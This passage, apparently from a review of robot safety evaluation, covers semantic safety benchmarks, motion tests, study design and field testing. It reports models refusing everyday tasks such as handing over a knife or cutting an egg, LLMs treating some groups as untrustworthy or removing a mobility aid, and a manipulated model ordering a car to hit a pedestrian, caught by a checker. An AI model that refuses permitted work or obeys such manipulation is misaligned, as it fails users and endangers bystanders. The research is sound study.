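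Training can reduce these errors. Jindal and colleagues trained an earlier Gemini Robotics model on 200 additional examples, each showing how to list the objects in a picture and check each one against the limit before answering. After reinforcement learning that penalised violations, the model broke fewer limits than any of the other models.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind's current system separates planning from movement. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, talks to people and plans the steps of a task. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 30 July 2026). The planner is therefore a natural place for safety rules in ordinary language, because it can withhold a step even if the vision-language-action model would carry it out.

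A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planner in this role. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to the kitchen errand than judging single sentences is, because the planner has to keep applying its limits throughout the task. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, points out that Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV-Agentic scores in a separate safety report rather than with the launch.

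Google DeepMind did chart results for two other safety tests, which Utomo reproduces. One measures whether a model keeps to stated physical limits, and the other whether it detects a person within a metre.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
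| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

These are large improvements in three months, and they suggest that models now respect stated limits far better than models did in September 2025. The older robotics model was less safe on both tests than two general-purpose models, so a model made for robots is not necessarily better at keeping people safe.

Detecting people remains the weaker skill, and 93% is far below the reliability that performance level d requires. Speed is also a problem. Utomo reports that the version of ER 2 that accepts live video takes in only one image per second. A cook can walk 1.6 metres in that time, so he could be outside the one-metre zone in one image and touching the arm before the next.

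Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind did not guarantee that the equivalent stop in its previous models was safety-rated. In the ER 2 model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. On a strict reading, that could include carrying scalding tea past a cook.

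### Judging a sentence is not controlling an arm

All the ASIMOV scores above measure a model's answers. Even if a model answers correctly that the robot should hand over a knife handle-first, the robot may still turn the blade towards the person taking it as it extends its arm. Other tests therefore score the motion itself. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) draws this distinction when it compares ASIMOV with SAFE-SMART, a tool that translates requirements from ordinary language into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. Software can then check a recording of the robot's motion against those conditions.

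Take the rule "keep the mug upright until she has hold of it", and suppose an engineer decides that upright means within 15 degrees of vertical. If $\theta(t)$ is the mug's tilt at time $t$ and she takes hold of it at time $T$, the safety margin is

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\big(15^\circ-\theta(t)\big).$$

If a rule limits a mug's tilt to 15 degrees during a handover, a handover with a maximum tilt of 12 degrees passes by 3 degrees. One that briefly reaches 20 degrees fails by 5, even if no tea spills. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores vision-language-action models in a similar way and counts how often they complete a task unsafely, which an ordinary success rate does not show. However, its simulated scenes contain no people, and it does not yet cover burns or spilled liquids.

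Two studies from November 2026 included people in their test scenes. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a test in which language models control robot arms. On a physical robot, the tasks included moving a cleaver around a hand and passing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. In many trials the robot never began the required movement. In simulation, by contrast, the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks. Refusing to move a cleaver near a hand is reasonable, but passing someone a knife is an everyday task, and a kitchen assistant that cannot do it is of limited use.

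*Tripwire* (2026) has a language model write its own interrupts, short programs that stop the robot when, for instance, a camera image shows a person's hand close to the gripper. A robot running a policy called XR touched the person in 51% of 168 scenes when it worked alone, 39% when an ordinary language-model agent supervised it, and 19% with the interrupts. With the interrupts, it avoided contact partly by giving up. It neither touched the person nor finished the task in 42% of scenes, compared with 27% when nobody was there.

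A rule also cannot protect against something the robot does not measure. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a language model controlled a gripper whose software reported the position of the fingertip, but part of the finger extended 12 millimetres below that point. In six episodes, the model moved the reported point to 12 millimetres above the table, and the finger hit the table as the gripper closed. A written rule could have required more clearance, but the model had no information about how much it needed.

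Putting numbers in the rules removes doubt about what words like "slowly" mean. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives a language model directing a humanoid a set of rules based on ISO 10218, such as limiting speed to 30% of the maximum when a person is within a metre. The model receives the rules once, at the start, and a separate monitor records whether it complies. However, a conventional safety controller can more reliably enforce rules that are only about distance and speed. The language model is more useful for rules that no safety controller can apply, such as the one about peanuts.

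### Who writes the test, and who writes the rules?

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the questions in the first ASIMOV benchmark, generated and amended the rules, and answered the questions using those rules. If it failed to recognize a danger, it would write no question or rule about it, and the omission would not lower its score. Sermanet and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting human votes and basing some questions on real injuries. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each written scenario and video, and tested models from three companies.

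These are good precautions, but they leave gaps. The hospital reports describe people hurting themselves with slicers, ladders and hot irons, so they contain little about robots hurting people. Jindal and colleagues also discarded scenarios on which raters disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but removes the cases on which members of a household might also disagree.

A second model can also help when people trick a language model into ignoring its rules. Sermanet and colleagues used a separate model to check commands from seven driving situations in which an earlier study had manipulated a model into giving a harmful command, such as hitting a pedestrian. With suitable prompts, the checker caught all seven, even without a constitution, which suggests that the independent check mattered more than the wording of the rules. Seven cases are too few to show how well the check would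 work against someone who was also trying to fool the checker.

Rules also need to be written or edited locally. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would confine it to one room in most homes but might suit a clinic. In another demonstration, the model refused to cut an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call this a moral judgement on which people differ, and they want the people responsible for each place to review and edit its constitution. A family could do this for a page of rules but could hardly do it for 298,000 characters. Sermanet and colleagues add that those who vote on what is desirable should represent the people the robot will work among.

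Editing the rules may not be enough, because language models also have their own biases about people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) tested language models on decisions a robot might have to make, including how close to come to someone and whom to treat as a security risk. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Some also accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid.

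Checking instructions one at a time would catch the order to remove a wheelchair but could easily miss unequal treatment. If the robot stays two metres from one guest and one metre from another, neither distance breaks a rule. To find the difference, developers have to repeat the same errand, changing only the person's description or appearance, and compare the robot's distance, speed and whether it helps. They cannot hide who is in the room from the robot, because semantic safety requires it to treat some people differently. It has to distinguish a toddler from an adult before it offers hot tea, and the guest with the allergy from the one without. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between people the robot may act on.

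## Testing a robot with people

Developers still have to find out how a robot affects the people around it, whether its considerate behavior comes from a cost term, a learned policy or a written rule. Benchmarks of a model's answers, such as ASIMOV, cannot measure that effect.

The claim that a robot is "human-aware" is too broad to test. The developers of the kitchen robot could instead claim that its arm never hits the cook, that the woman gets her tea without waiting with her hand out, or that she feels safe as the gripper approaches. They can test the first claim with a contact sensor and the second with a stopwatch. To test the third, they have to ask her or watch how she reacts.

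Researchers usually test a new robot in simulation, then in the laboratory, and then in the field, because a bad policy does the least damage in simulation. Francis and colleagues describe a cycle in which problems observed in the field become scenarios for the next laboratory study.

| Stage | What researchers can learn | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the robot fails in thousands of repeatable situations | Simulated people may make way more reliably than real ones, and they have no feelings to report |
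| Laboratory | Whether a change to the robot changes how people move and feel | Participants know they are in a study, are often students and meet the robot only briefly |
| Field | Which problems arise in ordinary use, and how often | No encounter repeats exactly, and people get used to the robot or avoid it |

### Describing the test

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know what everyone in it was supposed to do. Francis and colleagues propose a scenario card, a short standard description of the setting, the robot's task, the people's behaviour and the criteria for success. They recommend reusing common scenarios, such as a blind corner, a narrow doorway or an object handover. A card for the mug errand might read:

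| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare ways of bringing a hot drink to a seated person in a small kitchen |
| Layout | A short route behind the cook and a longer one round the table |
| Robot's task | Carry a mug with a lid from the counter to the woman's hand |
| People's behaviour | The cook makes pasta and moves between stove and sink; the woman reads, and takes the mug when she likes |
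| Success | She has the mug within 60 seconds, with no spill and no unwanted contact |
| Failures to record | Contact, spill, blocked route to the sink, timeout, operator stepping in |

The card does not tell the cook to let the robot pass, because that would script the cooperation the researchers want to measure. Francis and colleagues also warn against describing behaviour so narrowly that natural variations no longer count as the same scenario.

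### Measuring the robot's path

Researchers can calculate many measures from recorded positions alone. These are cheap and repeatable, but an inconsiderate robot can do well on any one of them:

| Measure | Calculation | How an inconsiderate robot can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of errands completed | It pushes past people to arrive |
| Collision rate | Contacts per errand | It stays on its charger |
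| Minimum distance | Smallest gap to anyone | People jump out of its way |
| Time to collision | Time until contact if everyone keeps their present velocity | It passes 5 centimetres behind someone without ever being on course to hit them |
| Path irregularity | Unnecessary turning per metre travelled | It drives straight at people |

A considerate robot can also score badly on efficiency. Success weighted by path length, a common efficiency score, multiplies success (1 or 0) by the shortest possible path length divided by the actual one. A robot that reaches its goal by the 6-metre route round the table instead of the 4-metre route behind the cook scores 0.67 instead of 1.

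Francis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting as many standard measures as feasible, with stated thresholds that suit the setting. A minimum distance of half a metre makes sense for the cook but not for the woman, since the robot has to come within her reach. They also recommend reporting distributions with the averages, because an average can hide a close pass. A robot that always stays 80 centimetres from the cook has the same average as one that stays 88 centimetres away on nine errands and 8 centimetres away on the tenth.

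### Who got out of the way?

People are good at avoiding robots, which can hide a robot's faults. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person who started 20 metres apart and swapped places. Each either gave way early or carried straight on as if the other were not there.

| | Only the person gives way | Only the robot gives way | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
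| Robot's average speed | 1.00 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| Robot's highest acceleration | 0 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² |
| Average clearance | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.63 s | 3.63 s | 4.79 s |
| **Conflict intensity** | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| **Responsibility (robot, person)** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The robot that barged through had the smoothest motion. Its clearance and time to collision were the same as when the robot did all the avoiding, and neither was low enough to count as critical. The last two rows are Wenzel and Probst's own measures. They start from the distance $d_c$ at which the two would pass if both kept their present velocities, and calculate a conflict potential

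$$CP=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_c}{s_R+s_H}\right),$$

where $s_R$ and $s_H$ are the radii of the robot and the person. Conflict intensity is $CP$ added up over time, so resolving a conflict early keeps it low. Responsibility is the share of the initial conflict that each of them removes by changing speed or direction.

Suppose the robot and the cook each have a radius of 0.3 metres and are heading straight for each other, so $CP$ is 1. If the cook steps aside so that their centres would pass 0.36 metres apart, $CP$ falls to $1-0.36/0.6=0.4$. If the robot then turns enough to reduce $CP$ to 0, the cook's responsibility is 0.6 and the robot's is 0.4.

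These measures capture cooperation, not safety. If the robot stops in front of the cook while he keeps walking straight at it, $CP$ stays at 1 and the robot's responsibility is zero, even though stopping may have been the safest action. Wenzel and Probst tested only simple simulated agents and did not ask whether people prefer robots that take more responsibility. Stratton and colleagues, however, used a similar score in their study of prediction and found that people left most of the collision avoidance to the robot.

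### Waiting times and questionnaires

Guy Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) deals with tasks shared by a person and a robot. Its objective measures of fluency are the percentages of time that the person is idle, that the robot is idle, and that both are active, along with the delay between one finishing an action and the other starting. If a handover takes 20 seconds and the person waits with a hand out for 3 of them, the person is idle for 15% of the time. The delay is negative if the person starts to reach while the gripper is still moving, which can mean that the two are well coordinated or that the person is impatient.

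Waiting also matters to onlookers. *Designing for Difference* (Livanec, Londoño and colleagues, 2025) showed 112 people online videos of a person and a robot unpacking shopping in a kitchen. Viewers gave the lowest ratings to the version in which the robot dealt with all its own items before passing over anything for the fridge, so that the person had to stand and wait. They gave higher ratings when the robot put items into the person's hand than when it put them on the table. The person was a young woman, a young man, a disabled man or an older woman, and viewers were more sensitive to the robot's behaviour when the person was older. However, viewers were rating someone else's interaction, and they knew that the robot was a person in a full-body suit.

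Researchers use standard questionnaires to ask about feelings that they cannot time:

- **Godspeed** has five scales, for human-likeness, liveliness, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. People place the robot between opposite words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly".
- **RoSAS**, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, measures warmth, competence and discomfort. Participants in the 2026 hallway study rated the last two of these qualities.
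- **NASA-TLX**, the Task Load Index, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

The choice of questionnaire depends on the claim being tested. Livanec and colleagues used only Godspeed's scales for likeability and intelligence, which could miss that people find a robot alarming even though they like it. NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task is, including tasks done with software. *RoboPlayground* (2026) used it with 26 people to compare three systems for writing robot tests. In the kitchen, it could show that cooking had become harder with the robot around, even if the cook likes the robot.

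Francis and colleagues recommend short questionnaires, because people's answers become less reliable as questionnaires get longer. They also suggest answer options that match the question, such as a range from "unsafe" to "safe" for a question about safety. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures whether scores on the items in a scale rise and fall together, but a consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues add that people may report high trust while hesitating or keeping away from the robot, so researchers should compare what people say with how they move.

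### Simulated people

A robot's score in simulation is only as good as the human model that controls the simulated people. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier simulators, five of which move people by the social force model, ORCA or both. These rule-based people are too cooperative. They give way reliably, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and never freeze in alarm or take offence. Another of the seven, SocNavBench, replays recorded pedestrians, who do not cooperate at all because they keep to their recorded paths even if the robot is in the way.

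Some simulators offer more varied human behavior. In HuNavSim, which Francis and colleagues review, simulated people react to the robot with indifference, surprise, curiosity, fear or aggression, though engineers still have to write these reactions.

NavIsaacLab learns from data how people move. One network uses diffusion to generate a person's path for the next five seconds, based on their past movement, their neighbours and the map. A second network moves the 24 joints of a simulated body along that path. It is trained by reinforcement learning, and part of its reward comes from a third network that scores how closely the movements resemble motion-capture recordings.

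With the same body controller, simulated people following learned paths had a success rate of 88.7%, compared with 74.2% for those following social-force paths, and collided with one another less than half as often. Their postures covered about 90% of the typical poses in the motion-capture data, compared with about 35% for the animated people supplied with Nvidia's Isaac Sim software. Robots with cameras can therefore be tested around more realistic bodies.

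Xia and colleagues did not compare how simulated and real people react to a robot, so the weakness remains. Their simulated people also still collided with each other at a rate of 7.8%, so some collisions in a robot's results could be the simulated person's fault. A policy trained in NavIsaacLab steered a real robot around people in a school corridor and a lobby without any adjustment, but these were two demonstrations, and nobody rated the robot.

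A better check would be to run several versions of a robot both in the simulator and among people, and see whether they rank in the same order. Until a simulator passes this check, developers can use the simulator to reject bad policies, as Francis and colleagues recommend, but a good score does not establish that people will be comfortable around the robot.

### A trend that broke down on the real robot

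Simulation can also misrepresent the robot's own body. Liu and colleagues tested this with Fitts' law, which describes how people take longer over harder reaches:

$$MT=a+b\log_2\frac{2D}{W}.$$

$MT$ is the movement time, $D$ the distance to the target and $W$ its width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the reach. For a target 2 centimetres wide, this difficulty is 4.3 at a distance of 20 centimetres and 5.6 at 50. Liu and colleagues reasoned that people expect this timing, so a robot that departs from it will be harder to anticipate.

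Researchers fixed a pencil to the left hand of a Unitree G1 humanoid. One operator guided the arm by hand to a 2-centimetre square as fast as possible, from 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres away, and produced 99 successful demonstrations. They then used behavioural cloning to train a small network to predict the next joint angles from the recent ones and the distance.

The researchers measured the fit to Fitts' law by $R^2$, the share of the variation in movement time that the formula explains. It was 0.741 for the human-guided movements and 0.596 for the policy in simulation, where time rose with difficulty at nearly the same rate. On the real robot, the relationship between time and difficulty did not hold. At lower joint stiffness, the arm sagged and drifted under gravity. Stiffer joints produced more successes but did not restore the relationship. In both simulation and reality, the pencil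 often reached the target and then circled it instead of stopping, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a training error measure that gives little guidance close to the target.

The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept because it involved one robot, one operator and one task. The policy also ran without feedback from the joints. It received its own previous predictions instead, so it could not correct for sagging, and the experiment cannot show whether a fault lay in the policy or in the controller, the body or the simulator.

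The timing comparison also used inconsistent endpoints. A human-guided movement ended when the arm stopped, but the robot's ended when the pencil entered the target, so the robot's times left out the circling. A simpler test, such as whether the pencil stays on the target for a second, would have exposed the circling directly. Nobody watched the arm and guessed where it was going, so the link between Fitts' law and what people can anticipate remains an assumption.

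### Designing a laboratory study

Suppose researchers want to know whether people feel safer taking the mug from a robot with a classical planner or one with a learned policy. In a within-subject study, every participant tries both versions, and the researchers compare each person's responses to the two. If they gave each version to a different group instead, the result could depend on which group had a few more people who are nervous around any robot.

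Suppose people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one person's ratings of the same robot vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 24 participants, the standard error of the difference between the versions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1.5^2+1^2)}{12}}\approx0.74 \quad\text{for two groups of 12,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\times1^2}{24}}\approx0.29 \quad\text{within subjects.}$$

A study with separate groups would need 156 people to match the within-subject precision. The calculation assumes that everyone responds to the change in the same way, so the real advantage of the within-subject design may be smaller.

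The drawback is that earlier handovers affect later ones. People relax with practice, or stay tense after a fright. Researchers therefore balance the order of the versions. With four, A to D, they can give a quarter of the participants each of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each version then comes once in every position and once immediately after each of the others. Balancing spreads these effects evenly but does not remove them. If version C is so alarming that it distorts reactions to every version after it, it is better to test each version on a separate group.

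Repeated ratings from one person are not independent. If 20 people each rate six handovers, the 120 ratings say only about as much about people's average comfort as single ratings from 27 people, using the same standard deviations. A mixed-effects model accounts for this:

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+\beta_2t_{ij}+u_i+v_ix_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s rating of handover $j$, $x_{ij}$ is 0 for the planner and 1 for the learned policy, and $t_{ij}$ is the handover's place in the order. The average difference between the versions is $\beta_1$. The term $u_i$ accounts for participants who rate everything high or low, $v_i$ for participants whose preference between the versions is stronger or weaker than average, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for chance. A large spread in $v_i$ is worth reporting because it means that no single version suits everyone.

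Even a well-designed study is limited if it draws on too narrow a group of participants. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) randomised the order of the versions it tested and did not tell people which one they were using, but its 18 participants came from a university campus, 14 were men and the average age was 25. Francis and colleagues warn that students in technical subjects may already be used to robots. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) recruited people who look after older adults, including nurses, doctors, therapists, relatives and neighbours. These caregivers taught a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research house and chose the tasks themselves on the last visit. To test the mug errand, researchers would also need to recruit the older adults.

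Repeat sessions matter because a new robot can seem better, or more frightening, than it will in a month. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that 57% of studies had a single session, 36% had several, and the rest did not report the number. Some researchers look for learning within a session. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared each person's first three trials with the rest, but five to seven trials per person cannot show how people feel after weeks with a robot.

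The same study illustrates why people should test the whole robot. Twelve adults used speech and pointing to find hidden objects with the robot. When it perceived them correctly, its learned policy chose a suitable response about 98% of the time, but the complete system did so only 90% of the time. Misheard words, misread gestures and people's own mistakes caused most of the failures, and testing the policy alone would not have revealed them.

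### One path from three viewpoints

People see a passing robot from the ground, while engineers often judge its path from above. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people, with an average age of 27, a robot driving between two groups of three pedestrians walking towards each other. Participants watched from overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, and from the position of the farthest pedestrian in the same group.

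The robot followed a path from either the dynamic window approach, which is a classical planner, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Both paths passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and about 2.5 metres from the farthest, but the robot moved aside earlier on the learned path. In a third version, the robot followed the learned path and also nodded its head. Each participant saw all nine combinations in a balanced order and rated them out of 7 for sociability, with words such as "friendly", and for disturbance, with words such as "creepy".

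| | Overhead | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sociability:** classical | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
| Learned | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Learned, with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 |
| **Disturbance:** classical | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Learned | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Learned, with nod | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |

Across the three versions, disturbance ratings averaged 2.74 from nearby and 2.26 from overhead, a statistically significant difference. Sociability ratings did not differ significantly between the two views. The study supports the warning that overhead views understate how disturbing a close pass is. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that sociability scores from overhead simulations are not valid for people on the ground, but their sociability ratings alone do not establish this.

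From nearby, people rated the learned path as more sociable than the classical one ($p=0.009$), and the nod raised its rating further ($p=0.023$). A $p$-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. Agrawal and colleagues made six such comparisons without correcting for their number. The simplest correction requires a $p$-value below $0.05/6$, or about 0.0083, and neither result meets it. The robot also slowed to 60% of its speed while nodding, so people may have liked the slower approach rather than the nod.

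Each policy supplied only one path, so even a firm difference would apply to those two paths and not to the two kinds of policy in general. Both paths passed people at the same distance, so the comparison also cannot show whether either policy usually leaves more room. Virtual reality removed the robot's noise and any risk of contact. People's existing anxiety about dealing with robots explained 39% of the variation in their average sociability ratings, which is a good reason to have the same person rate each version being compared.

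### Moving into the field

People in a laboratory agree to be near a robot and pay attention to it, while people in the field are late, distracted or carrying things. Participants at a symposium told Francis and colleagues about several robots that had a good record around their developers but then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way. A company that tests a home robot for months in its employees' homes could make the same mistake.

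Field records need to include how familiar each person is with the robot. They should also report collisions, near misses and operator interventions per encounter, which are more informative than distance driven. Francis and colleagues mention a Google deployment that collected more than 3,000 kilometres of driving, but driving through empty corridors doesn't show how a robot behaves around people.

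Researchers can also interview people just after they meet a robot. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interviewed passers-by about a cleaning robot at a railway station. This method records people's immediate reactions, but it can miss anyone who took another route to avoid the robot. In a home, it might similarly miss a cook who now makes dinner before the robot begins its rounds.

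### What no collisions can establish

Suppose the robot completes $n$ errands without hitting anyone. If its true collision rate is $p$ and the errands are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Errands without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
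|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A demonstration typically consists of twenty trials. If the robot completes them all without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as one in seven errands. Even after 300 trials without a collision, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, which would mean a collision every ten days for a robot that runs ten errands a day.

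The bound is weaker still if the errands are not independent. Suppose 10 people each take part in 30 clean errands. If the robot tends to hit a particular kind of person, such as someone with a walking frame, the bound depends on the number of people tested, not the number of errands. With 10 people, the upper bound on the share of people the robot endangers is 26%. With 300 clean errands, each involving a different person, it would be 1%.

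Trials alone cannot establish the reliability that safety standards require. Performance level d, for example, requires a safety function to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by trial, engineers would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, or 1,000 robots running day and night for four months. They therefore analyse the hardware instead, and keep safety functions simple enough to analyse. Retraining a policy also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because those trials tested the old version. Near misses are common enough to count in a short study, but developers have to check that the near-miss rate rises and falls with the collision rate.

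### How often do researchers test with people?

Human–robot interaction researchers routinely test with people, but mostly in laboratories. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of work in the age of large language models, counts 70 papers with questionnaires, 58 with laboratory experiments, 52 with technical evaluations and 17 with field deployments. These counts overlap because many papers used more than one method.

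The benchmarks researchers use to compare robot-learning policies make it easy to test without people. Francis and colleagues compared nine social-navigation benchmarks in 2023, eight of which run in simulation. The ninth, a protocol from Google, uses real people and is the only one they credit outright with basing its evaluation on human data. None of the nine had a fully validated questionnaire, although Google's was being validated. Agrawal and colleagues say that most social-navigation studies either omit people's ratings or collect them from a few participants in a scripted laboratory setting.

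Part of the difference is reasonable. A paper about a faster training method may not need participants, and an untested policy should not be run near people. But researchers who call a policy comfortable or socially compliant are making a claim about people's reactions. Measuring the clearance around a simulated pedestrian can't replace asking the person who has to take the mug from the robot.
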